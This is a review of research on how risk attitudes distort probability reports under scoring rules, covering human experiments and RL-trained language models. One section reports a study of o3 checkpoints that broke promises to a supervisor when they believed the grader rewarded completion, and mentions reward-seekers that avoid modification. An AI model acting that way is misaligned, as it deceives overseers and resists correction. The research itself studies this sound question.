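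Under the quadratic score, when a report is above one half, the worst outcomes are the wrong answers. They make up 1 − p of all outcomes but (1 − p)/α of the worst fraction α, so the best report is 1 − (1 − p)/α, or one half if that is higher. At α = 0.2, every credence from 0.1 to 0.9 produces a report of one half. Adding the point for a correct answer distorts reports further, since every credence up to 0.8 would then produce a report of 0.

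The table shows the best reports under the quadratic score alone, ignoring any penalty for leaving the starting model.

| Credence | Average reward | Exponential, β = 2 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

These numbers depend on where the uncertainty lies. Both objectives apply their curve to one prompt at a time, over the spread of rewards among the model's own samples. The table therefore describes a model that answers the same question correctly in some samples and wrongly in others. Suppose instead that the model always gives the same answer to a given question, and is unsure only because one in ten of its answers to similar questions is wrong. Then the reward for any one prompt does not vary and the curve has nothing to bend. The objectives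 simply average over prompts, and the honest report is still the best one. (For the exponential objective this holds up to β = 2. Above that, it starts to reward a scatter of different numbers for credences near one half.)

*RiskPO* pools results across questions, so it would affect that kind of uncertainty as well. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, were trying to stop models from becoming overconfident early in training and giving up on hard problems. Their objective is

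(1 + ω) ∫ r dF over the lowest 20% of rewards + ∫ r dF over the next 60%

where F is the distribution of rewards and ω, which is zero or more, sets the extra weight on bad outcomes. The top 20% count for nothing. Since a single maths answer is only right or wrong, Ren and colleagues add up the scores of five questions and apply the formula to the total.

In the training update, the formula works like a piecewise-linear utility function, with a slope of 1 + ω for low rewards, 1 for middling ones and zero for the highest. Suppose a trainer applied it to the quadratic score, one question at a time, and wrong answers scored in the low range and right answers in the middle range. The report's odds would then be the credence's odds divided by 1 + ω, the same formula as for loss aversion. With ω = 1, a credence of 0.9 would become a report of 0.82. Training would also no longer favor very confident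 reports, because the highest scores earn no extra credit. Bundling would probably soften both effects, since a question's weight would also depend on the results of the other four questions.

Jiang and colleagues promote exploration with a risk-seeking objective, and Ren and colleagues with a risk-averse one. When Ren and colleagues tested a risk-seeking version of their own method, the variety of the model's outputs fell sharply. But both methods give more weight to hard questions. The exponential objective magnifies a rare success among many attempts at one question, while RiskPO magnifies bundles with low totals. Their effects on confidence reports would still be opposite, which is a good reason to check the formula before relying on the label.

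### A price for errors is not curvature

In research on abstention, where a model may decline to answer, "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" usually refer to the penalty for a mistake. In the scheme of Terven and colleagues, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns 0. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has an expected reward of p − τ, so a risk-neutral model should answer whenever p is above τ. At τ = 0.85, it will decline many questions that it would probably get right, simply because a mistake loses 0.85 and a correct answer earns 0.15.

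Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent scheme. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. They also show how such prices relate to scoring rules. If the model states a confidence q, and the system answers only when q is at least t, then averaging a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

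c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from a constant, this is the reward that Damani and colleagues use. A quadratic score is therefore an average over many possible prices for errors.

Curvature in the model's utility function would change the credence above which it answers. Under Terven and colleagues' rewards, a CARA model with θ = 1 and a threshold of t = 0.85 should answer only above a credence of about 0.91. Wu and colleagues' rewards equal these divided by 1 − t, which does not change when a risk-neutral model answers. But at t = 0.85 the division makes the rewards almost seven times as large, so the same CARA model should answer only above a credence of 0.998.

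Excessive caution under such a scheme does not necessarily indicate curvature either. When Wu and colleagues stated the threshold in the prompt and trained a model on the matching rewards, its refusal rate barely changed with the threshold. It refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty and no degree of risk aversion would justify a refusal. They attribute the failure to a noisy training signal that kept the model from learning a coherent strategy.

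### Models that aim at their grader

A model must care about reward to value it with diminishing or increasing returns. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for something close to caring about reward in intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3. These versions came from a training run that built up capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

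To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who demand honesty. For the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who demand finishing the task at all costs. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task.

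*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a version of the model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The rates for an early version were 40% and 24%. The model's preferences on neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, also shifted towards the grader's during training, though less clearly on some tasks than on others.

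This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce models that seek whatever their grader rewards, at least in coding tasks and before safety training. *Physics of RL* also gives a theoretical reason to expect more such models. In its toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the reward helps in every environment.

Whether such a model shades its confidence reports depends on how it values a larger reward against a smaller one, which the o3 experiments do not measure. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* says it is quite plausible that preferences of this kind take little to satisfy. That would suggest that each additional reward matters less to the model, and so that it would hedge its reports.

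The amount of hedging would depend on the range of reward over which the curve bends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode. If an episode contains a hundred questions, a curve that bends noticeably over the whole episode's reward is nearly straight over the part that depends on one confidence report.

Other reward-seekers would not fit a smooth curve. Højmark and colleagues count models as reward-seekers even if they seek approval only to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Such a model might want just enough reward to escape correction and be indifferent to any more.

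A reward-seeker's reports also depend on what it believes about the grader. If it expects the grader to prefer confident answers, it will exaggerate its confidence. An observer who knows only the official scoring rule will then conclude that it is risk-seeking, even if it values every unit of reward equally.

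## Experiments with people: distorted reports and correction curves

People's reports may be distorted by curved utility, loss aversion, probability weighting or a mixture of these, so economists often can't tell which formula would recover a credence from a report. One solution is to measure the distortion directly, by observing what a person reports when the probability is known and using those reports to interpret the same person's reports when it isn't.

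### How a correction curve works

The experimenter first collects a person's probability reports for events with known chances, such as dice rolls, and pays for them under the same scoring rule as the reports that need correcting. Plotting these reports against the known chances gives a curve. When the same person later reports on an event whose chance is unknown, the experimenter uses the curve to find the known chance that matches the report. Someone who says 70% when they know the chance is 80% presumably also has a credence of 80% when they say 70% about rain tomorrow.

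Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) tested the method, which they credit to an anonymous referee, in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?* For the known chances, their subjects chose among gambles instead of stating probabilities. Each sheet listed 21 gambles, which paid what reports of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on would have earned under the quadratic rule. On the sheet for an 80% chance, the gamble matching an honest report paid 9,600 points with 80% probability and 3,600 otherwise. A risk-averse subject might prefer the gamble matching a report of 70%, which paid 9,100 or 5,100 with the same probabilities.

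Each subject filled in nine sheets, for chances from 10% to 90%. The sheets for 20% and 80% offered the same gambles with the columns swapped, so both measured the same preference, and Sonnemans and Offerman averaged the two results. They did the same for the other pairs.

One subject's curve has a height of 62.5% at a known chance of 60%, and 77.5% at a known chance of 70%. Suppose this subject reports 70% for an event of unknown chance. That is halfway between the two heights, so the credence is halfway between the two chances:

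60 + 10 × (70 − 62.5)/(77.5 − 62.5) = 65

This subject exaggerated, as a risk seeker would, so the correction lowers the report to 65%. At a known chance of 90%, the same subject chose the gamble that matched a report of 100%. The curve is therefore flat from 90% to 100%, and a report of 100% could come from any credence in that range. Sonnemans and Offerman correct it to the midpoint, 95%. They exclude any subject whose curve slopes downward anywhere, because such a curve can't sensibly be inverted.

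### A first test finds little to correct

Sonnemans and Offerman applied the method to 21 subjects in Amsterdam and excluded three whose curves sloped downward. In the main task, subjects watched 20 tosses of a coin that was equally likely to be fair or "false", and reported the probability that it was false. A false coin repeated its previous outcome with a probability of 0.7.

Only two subjects always chose the gamble with the highest expected value, but most of the others came close. The absolute difference between report and corrected credence averaged 3.6 percentage points and was five points or less in 79% of decisions. One subject's reports differed by about ten points. The corrections went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the average report (60.8%) was close to the average corrected credence (60.3%). Sonnemans and Offerman found no systematic bias and considered this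 reassuring for earlier experiments that used the quadratic rule without a correction.

An observer who applied Bayes' rule to the same tosses would have given an average probability of 45.9%. The subjects saw patterns in random sequences, and the correction left nearly all of that error in place. It should, because a correction curve is meant to recover what people believe, even when they are wrong.

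The test could easily have missed some kinds of distortion. A subject could earn at most 1.25 guilders (about 56 US cents) from one judgment, and the experimenters paid for every judgment, so good and bad luck tended to average out. The gambles came in steps of five points, too coarse to detect slight distortions. Since the known chances were multiples of ten, a subject who reported 50% for every chance from 43% to 57% would have looked honest.

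### The 2009 experiment

*A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extended the theory of the correction to people who do not maximise expected utility, and tested it in a larger experiment. Subjects first made 100 judgments about real shares on the Amsterdam stock exchange. They saw a chart of a share's price from January to June of an unnamed year and judged how likely the price on 31 December was to lie in a shaded area. They then judged how likely each of 20 statements about a roll of two ten-sided dice was to be true, such as "the outcome is in the range 01-25". The dice reports supplied the correction curve for the share reports.

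In their instructions to subjects, published as an appendix, Offerman and colleagues explain the quadratic rule with a thought experiment about snow in Amsterdam. If snow fell in 35 Marches out of 100, someone who reported 35% every year would earn 772,500 points, and someone who reported 30% would earn 770,000. Honest reporting earns the most, though only 0.3% more than reporting 30%. But they then tell subjects that each statement in the real experiment comes up only once, that there is no right or wrong answer, and that subjects should choose what they like best.

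There were three treatments:

- In the first, called ONE, the experimenters drew one of the 120 statements at random and paid one euro for every 500 points, so a single judgment could earn up to €20.
- In the second, ALL, they added up all 120 scores and divided by 60,000. The maximum was again €20, but no single judgment could earn more than about 17 cents.
- The third, ALLnp, paid in the same way as ALL but removed the language of probability. Subjects reported "a number" and looked up the resulting scores in a table.

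Comparing the first two shows whether people hedge more when everything depends on one judgment. The third controls for the possibility that subjects report honestly only because the word "probability" suggests they should.

The clearest distortion was that subjects reported 50% too often. Offerman and Palley, who review the experiment, write that its 93 subjects reported exactly 50% in 15.3% of cases. The 20 dice events had known chances from 5% to 100% in steps of five points, so honest subjects would have reported 50% for one event, or 5% of cases. The average subject reported it for about three. Kothiyal and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss of information around one half in this experiment as not prominent. If the three events were those at 45%, 50% and 55%, the flat stretch in the reports would be narrow, but the same average could also come from a few people who reported 50%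 for nearly everything.

This result looks different from the one in 2001 because the two studies measured different things. Sonnemans and Offerman averaged corrections that went up for some subjects and down for others. Such an average can hide a habit of reporting 50%. Counting the reports at 50% reveals that habit, and a grid with steps of five points shows it better than a grid with steps of ten.

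The payments and instructions also differed. The 2001 study paid a small sum for every judgment, while some subjects in the 2009 study had up to €20 depending on one answer. Sonnemans and Offerman also told subjects that reporting their true beliefs was in their best interest, which may have discouraged hedging. These explanations are plausible, but so much changed between the studies that their results alone cannot show which difference mattered most.

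### Changing the payments instead of the reports

Estimating a correction curve requires many extra judgments from each person. Offerman and Palley wanted a scoring rule under which people would report honestly without correction. Because they attribute the excess of 50% reports mainly to loss aversion, they kept the gains of the quadratic rule and divided its losses by a factor L.

In the experiment, a report of 50% always paid €12. Under the ordinary rule, a report of 70% paid €13.92 if the event happened and €9.12 if it didn't, a gain of €1.92 or a loss of €2.88 relative to the €12. Dividing the loss by 2.4, for example, reduces it to €1.20 and raises the lower payment to €10.80. Someone who feels losses 2.4 times as strongly as gains would feel the €1.20 loss as €2.88, so an honest report is again their best choice.

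If loss aversion is the only distortion, the best L equals the person's loss-aversion coefficient. Offerman and Palley also allowed for curved utility and probability weighting, and calculated a single L from the average parameters in earlier studies of choices under risk. They recommend using this value without measuring each person first.

An experiment in Amsterdam tested the idea on 183 students. Each student judged 20 events with known chances, and the computer picked one of the judgments for payment. One group faced the ordinary quadratic rule, a second a medium adjustment, and a third the large adjustment derived from the model. In the fourth group, each student first chose one of 12 coin-flip gambles, and that choice set the student's own L.

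| Adjustment of losses | Students | Average error (points) | Average pull toward 50% (points) | Reports of exactly 50% | The same, at chances of 45% and 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 12.9 | 12.0 | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| Medium | 42 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 23.5% | 39.3% |
| Large | 46 | 7.9 | −1.0 | 10.1% | 22.8% |
| Individual | 50 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 16.0% | 24.0% |

Under the ordinary rule, students shifted their reports toward 50% by an average of 12 points, and two in five reports were exactly 50%. The large adjustment removed almost all of the average shift. It also reduced the share of students whose reports only weakly followed the true chances (a rank correlation of 0.5 or less) from 20% to 2.2%.

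Tailoring the adjustment to each student's loss aversion did not improve the results. The tailored adjustment had a slightly, but not significantly, larger average error than the two uniform adjustments, and it removed significantly less of the pull toward 50% than the large one did. Offerman and Palley conclude that differences between people matter less than the average tendency. But they measured each student's loss aversion with a single choice among 12 gambles, which is a noisy measure, and tailoring might have been worthwhile with a better one.

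Differences between people may still matter. In the individual treatment, 14% of students chose the gamble that a risk-neutral person would choose. Risk-neutral people should exaggerate under the adjusted rule, because it makes losses too small for them. A new calculation with L at 2.4 puts the best report for a risk-neutral person with a credence of 70% at about 85%. The average bias under the large adjustment may have been near zero partly because some students' exaggeration offset others' hedging. An average error of 7.9 points remained, so removing the bias did not make each report accurate.

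### Measuring the curve where reports stick at one half

Kothiyal and colleagues add a constant to the score for a true claim. This removes the flat stretch at 50% and also solves a problem with the curve below 50%.

Under the quadratic rule, a report below 50% pays more if the event does not happen, so the experimenter learns only how heavily the subject weights the event's not happening. Offerman and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that a person's credences in an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, which let them measure the upper half of the curve and derive the lower half by symmetry. With the added constant, a true claim pays at least as much as a false one at every report, so the experimenter can measure the whole curve directly.

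The constant changes the shape of the curve but not the method of inverting it. Kothiyal and colleagues prove that this method works without measuring the utility function or the probability weights, because any distortion affects both reports equally. The proof covers all proper rules with bounded scores, which excludes the logarithmic rule.

The pessimist in Kothiyal and colleagues' illustrations has square-root utility and, without the constant, a curve that is flat from 43% to 57%. With the constant, credences of 43%, 50% and 57% lead to reports of about 34%, 38% and 42%, by a new calculation. An experimenter can now tell the three apart, but 14 points of credence have shrunk to about seven or eight points of report, so any careless error in the report nearly doubles when the experimenter converts it back. In their purely theoretical article, Kothiyal and colleagues warn that shallow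 stretches of a curve are sensitive to noise, and they leave the choice of the best rule for each range to future work.

### Higher pay and a stake in the outcome

The Amsterdam experiments paid modest amounts, and their subjects had no other reason to care how an event turned out. In *Eliciting Beliefs* (working paper 2010, journal article 2013), Armantier and Treich varied both conditions. They ran their experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where their budget could pay for unusually high stakes. The 301 subjects were current or former university students.

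Each subject considered 30 events that depended on a roll of two ten-sided dice. For each event, the subject chose one of 149 rows in a table. Each row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't. The payments followed the quadratic rule, but the table didn't mention probabilities. The experimenters then drew one event at random and paid everyone in the session according to the row they had chosen for it.

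In the control treatment, the maximum payment was 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a university graduate's average monthly starting salary. A third group saw the same large payments in the table but knew that they were hypothetical and that everyone would receive a flat 3,000 francs. Two more groups faced the control payments plus a bonus of either 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened.

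Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to the reports in each treatment. Honest reports would give a slope of 1, and a lower slope means that the reports are closer together than the chances are. The crossing point is the chance at which the fitted report is accurate. The table gives the slope and crossing point for the simplest events, such as "the number drawn is between 1 and 25". The two columns of reports are new calculations from the fitted curves.

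| Treatment | Slope at the crossing point | Crossing point | Fitted report at a chance of 25% | Fitted report at a chance of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.74 | 48% | 31% | 84% |
| Tenfold pay | 0.29 | 50% | 43% | 67% |
| Hypothetical pay | 0.90 | 50% | 27% | 88% |
| Small bonus | 0.62 | 43% | 32% | 79% |
| Large bonus | 0.52 | 39% | 32% | 74% |

Higher pay made reports much less informative. For an event with a 90% chance, the fitted report fell from 84% to 67%. This shows that paying more for accuracy can make reports less accurate. It also contradicts constant relative risk aversion, under which multiplying all the payments by the same factor should not change the reports.

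CARA predicts the right direction but somewhat too large an effect. If the control treatment's maximum payment is one unit, a θ of about 0.8 reproduces the control reports. Under CARA, multiplying the payments by ten should raise θ to 8, but a new calculation puts the θ that matches the actual reports between 4 and 6. People's behaviour in this experiment therefore lies between the predictions of the two convenient families of utility functions, and nearer to CARA's.

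Subjects who received a flat fee were the least biased, though their reports were noisier and ranked more events in the wrong order. Sonnemans and Offerman had compared the quadratic rule with a flat fee in a second experiment. Their subjects could watch up to 20 spins of a wheel of fortune before estimating how much of it was blue. The 33 subjects on a flat fee watched about as many spins as the 23 paid by the rule, and their estimates were about as good. Three of the 23 reported 50% for long stretches, one of them in 16 of the 20 rounds. For a simple task, then, a scoring rule may give people a reason to hedge without making them try much harder. Sonnemans and Offerman still prefer to pay for accuracy, because people may be less diligent when the task is dull or competes with another one.

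The bonuses give the reporter a stake in the event, which in theory should lower a risk-averse person's reports. With the small bonus, the curve should cross the line of honest reports at a chance of 25%. With the large one, every report should be too low. (The extra point for a correct answer that some trainers add to a model's reward equals one full unit of the score. The two bonuses here were half a unit and two units.)

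Reports did fall, but only for likely events. With the θ of 0.8 that fits the control treatment, CARA predicts that subjects will report a 90% chance as 79% with the small bonus and 61% with the large one. The fitted reports were 79% and 74%. For a 25% chance, CARA predicts reports of 25% and 11%, but the fitted reports stayed at 32% with either bonus, almost the same as without one. The crossing points of 43% and 39% were therefore much higher than the theory predicts. Subjects seem to have insured themselves against losing the bonus when they expected to win it, and to have largely ignored it when they didn't.

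In the last two treatments, subjects could bet part of a 2,000-franc endowment on the event, at either double or quadruple returns. In theory, anyone who bets some but not all of the money should give the same report whatever their credence, 50% at double returns and 25% at quadruple returns, because they can adjust their exposure with the bet. The actual curves had slopes of 0.54 and 0.50, flatter than in the control treatment but far from flat. Subjects bet heavily on likely events and lowered their reports on those events, using the scoring rule as insurance for the bet.

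A correction curve measured under one set of payments will give the wrong credence under another. At tenfold pay, the typical report for an event with a 90% chance was 67%. Someone who corrected that report with the curve from the control treatment would infer a credence of about 72%. An unnoticed bonus or side bet causes the same kind of error, and Armantier and Treich point out that outside the laboratory, experimenters usually can't observe what else a reporter stands to gain or lose.

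### Do people treat known and unknown chances alike?

With dice, the experimenter knows the chance, so any consistent gap between it and the reports is a measurable distortion. For the share prices in the 2009 experiment, there is no known chance to compare with the reports, and whether a price ended in the shaded area doesn't show what a subject believed beforehand. The correction works for shares only if people report a 70% credence about a share in the same way as they report a known 70% chance.

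Armantier and Treich found that the slope differed even among events with known chances. Their 30 events came in three sets with the same ten probabilities. In the first set, the chance was easy to see. In the second, subjects had to work out the probability that two dice would sum to a number in a given range. In the third, a coin toss decided which of two ranges would count. In the control treatment, the slope was 0.74 for the simple events, 0.49 for the sums and 0.56 for the coin tosses.

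An experimenter would get a different correction curve from each of these sets. A report of 75% corresponds to a credence of about 81% on the curve for simple events and about 89% on the curve for sums. Armantier and Treich note that this is a problem for Offerman and colleagues' method, because the correction depends on which kind of known chance the experimenter chooses.

They attribute the difference to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unclear. A simpler explanation is that many subjects couldn't work out the harder probabilities. On average, subjects put 0.77 of the ten sums on the wrong side of 50%, against 0.42 of the simple events. If confusion is the cause, the experimenter's "known" chance wasn't the subject's credence, and the problem is the choice of events. Either explanation supports calibrating on chances that the reporter can recognise at a glance. But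 the credences that need correcting are usually about hard questions, so easily recognised chances make the calibration events less like the real ones.

Aversion to ambiguity would cause a deeper problem. Suppose a subject has a credence of 50% that a share will rise, but treats the unknown chances that it will and won't rise like known chances of 40%. Under the rule that Kothiyal and colleagues propose, the corrected credences would be 40% and 40%, which add up to only 80%. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, a subject who is also pessimistic about known chances could report 50% both times, and because those reports add up to 100%, they wouldn't reveal the aversion. Kothiyal and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall reflects the person's beliefs or their attitude to uncertainty, and say that decision theorists have not agreed on an answer.

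Experimenters can at least check whether corrected credences are consistent with one another. Suppose a CARA reporter with θ = 1 has a credence of 30% in each of two events that can't both happen. The reporter will state about 36% for each event, which adds up to 72%, but only 57% for the claim that one of them will happen. If hedging is the whole problem, correction should close that gap. If a gap remains, either the person's credences don't add up or the person treats known and unknown chances differently, and experimenters can't tell which from the reports alone.

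## Rewards designed to work whatever the risk attitude

Economists can design the reward so that people do best by reporting honestly, even if they dislike or enjoy risk, instead of correcting the reports afterwards. One method requires the designer to know the reporter's utility function. Another rewards people with a chance of winning a prize, and in theory it works for anyone who prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

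### When the designer knows the utility function

People with curved utility maximise the average utility of their payment, so the designer can choose payments whose utility equals a proper score. If the score is h, the designer pays u⁻¹(h), the amount of money the reporter values at h. Liu and Saona attribute this observation to a 2010 paper by Fang and colleagues.

For a CARA reporter and the quadratic score S, payments that still run from 0 to 1 are

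payment = −(1/θ) × ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))S]

Suppose θ is 1 and the reporter's credence is 0.9. An honest report earns 0.983 if the claim is true and 0.128 if it is false, while a hedged report of 0.82 earns 0.946 or 0.232. Hedging reduces the reward by 0.037 in the likely case and raises it by 0.104 in the unlikely one. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, the loss is about 0.02 and the gain about 0.14. With the larger loss and smaller gain, hedging is no longer worthwhile for this reporter.

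Liu and Saona prove that every proper rule for a risk-averse CARA reporter has a structure similar to that of ordinary proper rules, which are generated by a convex curve. For each report, the expected value of e^(−θs), where s is the payment, is a straight line when plotted against the credence. The rule is proper if and only if these lines touch a positive concave curve from above, each at the credence equal to its report.

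The adjustment is only as good as the estimate of θ. If the designer assumes that θ is 1, a risk-neutral reporter with a credence of 0.9 does best by reporting about 0.96, and a reporter with a θ of 2 does best by reporting about 0.82. (Both figures are new calculations.)

### Fixed payments that work for every degree of risk aversion

A designer who doesn't know θ might look for payments that make honesty best at every value of θ. Liu and Saona prove that for a claim that is either true or false, only two kinds of rule qualify. In one, the payment doesn't depend on the report. In the other, reporters receive a fixed amount if the outcome they called more likely happens and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. The payments can vary somewhat for reports of exactly 0 or 1. Like the zero-one score, the second rule shows the designer which outcome the reporter considers more likely, but not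 the probability the reporter assigns to it.

The proof starts with an extremely risk-averse reporter, who considers only the worst payment each report could bring. If some reports had a better worst payment than others, this reporter would choose one of those reports whatever their credence. So all reports strictly between 0 and 1 must have the same worst payment. Two reports that give this payment for the same outcome must also pay the same for the other outcome, or one would always be better. So these reports can offer at most two different pairs of payments. Liu and Saona then show that reporters must switch from one pair to the other at a credence of exactly one half.

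According to Liu and Saona, Lambert reached a broader conclusion in 2011. His analysis covers people with many different risk attitudes, provided they assign probabilities to events and judge gambles by those probabilities. If payments depend only on the report and the outcome, a designer can generally learn only whether an event is more likely than not. But the designer can learn the exact probability by adding a random draw for a fixed prize.

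### Why chances of a prize remove the curvature

Suppose a reporter can receive only two amounts, a prize A or a smaller amount B. If the overall chance of winning the prize is P, expected utility is

P·u(A) + (1 − P)·u(B) = u(B) + P[u(A) − u(B)]

If a person receives A with probability P and B otherwise, their expected utility is a straight line in P, whatever the shape of their utility function u. Everyone who prefers A to B therefore wants P to be as large as possible. The curvature of u matters only when a person compares three or more amounts, since a straight line can always join two points.

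The designer's task is to make P largest for an honest report. *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a general method, which is to rescale any bounded proper score to run from 0 to 1 and use it as the chance of winning. The reporter's overall chance is then the expected score, which is highest at r = p. The logarithmic rule doesn't qualify in its usual form because its scores have no lower limit. The idea is much older than the 2013 paper, and lecture slides on belief elicitation by Healy and Kagel trace it through Savage's 1971 article to work by Smith in 1961.

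In 1987, Allen applied the idea to the probability of an event. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), Hossain and Okui turned it into a simple procedure that also works for other quantities. The experimenter draws a random number K between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the reporter wins the prize if the report's squared error is less than K.

Take a reporter with a credence of 0.9 who reports 0.9. The squared error is 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, so the chance that the error falls below K and the reporter wins is 99% or 19%. If K comes out at 0.7, the reporter wins if the claim is true and loses if it is false. A hedged report of 0.82 would have won either way, because its squared error for a false claim is only 0.67. But the hedged report does worse for some other draws. If K is 0.02, it loses even when the claim is true. Over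 all draws, the honest report wins 91% of the time and the hedged one 90.4%.

In Karni's 2009 mechanism, the experimenter again draws a random number k. If the report is at least k, the reporter wins a prize if the event happens. If the report is below k, the reporter instead gets a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability k. An honest report always gets the reporter the better of these two gambles. For example, if the reporter's credence is 0.9 and k is 0.85, an honest report gets them a bet with a 90% chance of winning by the reporter's estimate, while a report of 0.82 gets them a ticket with an 85% chance.

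Karni's mechanism still amounts to a quadratic score. Averaged over k, the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)²/2 if the event happens and (1 − r²)/2 if it doesn't. These chances are exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues gave their language models, which was a quadratic score plus a point for a correct answer.

Both mechanisms handle curved utility, and they also keep honesty the best strategy for people who distort probabilities, as long as those people always give more weight to a higher chance of winning than to a lower one. Hossain and Okui prove this for prospect theory, a model of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses, provided that reporters don't regard the smaller payment as a gain. Changing the error measure extends the method to other quantities. With absolute error instead of squared error, the best report of an unknown number is its median.

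Two requirements remain even under lottery payment. The reporter must have no other stake in the event, since Kadane and Winkler showed that such a stake can still distort reports. The reporter must also combine two layers of chance, weighting the 99% by the probability that the claim is true and the 19% by the probability that it is false. Economists call this the reduction of compound lotteries.

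### Encouraging early results

Hossain and Okui compared their binarized rule with the ordinary quadratic rule in an experiment on 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students learned how many of an urn's 100 balls were red, blue and black, and reported the probability that the next ball drawn would be a particular color, such as red. After ten practice rounds, each student played one paid round under each rule. The quadratic rule paid 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error. The binarized rule added 600 yen for a win and subtracted 200 yen for a loss, which gives an honest reporter the same average payment.

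The average squared error was 170 under the quadratic rule and 106 under the binarized rule, in squared percentage points. The typical error (the square root of each average) therefore fell from about 13 points to 10. Hossain and Okui overstate the gain when they describe the reports as eight points closer to the truth, because they take the square root of the difference between the two averages. The slope of the line relating reports to true probabilities rose from 0.84 to 0.92, and honest reports would give a slope of 1. Reports under the binarized rule still differed significantly from the true probabilities.

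Hossain and Okui also measured each student's risk aversion by asking how much a series of lotteries was worth to them. More risk-averse students gave flatter reports under the quadratic rule, as theory predicts, but risk aversion had no significant effect under the binarized rule. This difference is the experiment's most direct evidence that lottery payment removes the influence of risk attitudes, but it isn't strong evidence, because the two estimated effects differ by only about one standard error.

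In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated a company's earnings from ten forecasts. Because the uncertainty was symmetric around the average forecast, even a risk-averse student should have reported that average under the quadratic rule. The two rules performed about equally well, so the binarized rule helped only in the experiment where risk aversion should matter in theory. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, ran a close variant of the probability experiment with different people under each rule, and the results held.

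### The dispute over lottery payment

Many economists doubted that lottery payment would work so well. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink had tested it on other kinds of choices in 1999 and concluded that it produced behaviour further from risk neutrality than paying in money did. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, describe a consensus that such procedures work in theory but not in practice.

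They disagree with it. In a companion study of choices between gambles with known odds, they found that lottery payment did induce risk neutrality once they removed complications such as strategic games and payment for one choice out of many. It worked whether each person made one choice or several.

Their 2012 experiment tested whether the result extends to beliefs about unknown probabilities. The experimenters filled a cage with 100 red and white balls, in a proportion unknown to the subjects, and spun it ten times in full view. Each of 138 subjects then gave one estimate of the chance that a ball drawn from the cage would be red. For 68 of them, the quadratic rule paid up to $50 in cash. The other 70 earned points, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning $50. A report of 30%, for example, earned $25.50 or 51 points if the ball was red, and $45.50 or 91 points if it was white.

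Reports were on average 14.2 percentage points away from 50% when subjects earned cash and 18.7 when they earned points. Mild risk aversion should produce a gap of about this size. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a mildly risk-averse person with a credence of 30% reports 34%. The subjects who earned points were also closer to the true number of red balls, with an average error of 12.8, compared with 15.2 for those who earned cash.

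Some of the statistical support depends on the test. Harrison and colleagues found a significant difference in average distance from 50% (p = 0.02). When they compared the whole distributions, the difference was significant only after they left out a session in which the true proportion was close to half, where hedging would be hard to see.

As a further check, Harrison and colleagues estimated risk aversion from the choices of other people in the same population, and used that estimate to infer the credences of the subjects who earned cash. In the session with 17 red balls, the inferred credence was 30.2%, while the subjects who earned points reported 26.8% on average. The two didn't differ significantly in any session. But with fewer than 20 people in each group, a test could easily miss a difference of several percentage points, so this is weak evidence that lottery payment removed all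 of the distortion.

### Telling people how the payments work

These experiments compare two kinds of payment. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked whether the binarized rule's payments encourage honesty at all. If they do, people who know more about the payments should report more honestly.

Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, such as eight chances in ten. Their first task in each of ten rounds was to report that probability. (They then saw balls drawn from the urn and revised their report twice.) The binarized rule set their chance of winning $8. Everyone read that the most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. About 60 students took part in each of five treatments, which differed in what else they learned:

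- In the Information treatment, the students read a description of the rule, and the screen showed the chance of winning with each urn as they moved a slider. They also learned after each round what chance they had earned.
- In the Calculator treatment, they could also use a tool that combined the two chances into one overall chance of winning.
- In the No Information treatment, they learned nothing about how reports affected the chance of winning, beyond the statement that accuracy was best.
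- In the Feedback treatment, they started with no information, but learned after each round what chance their reports had earned.
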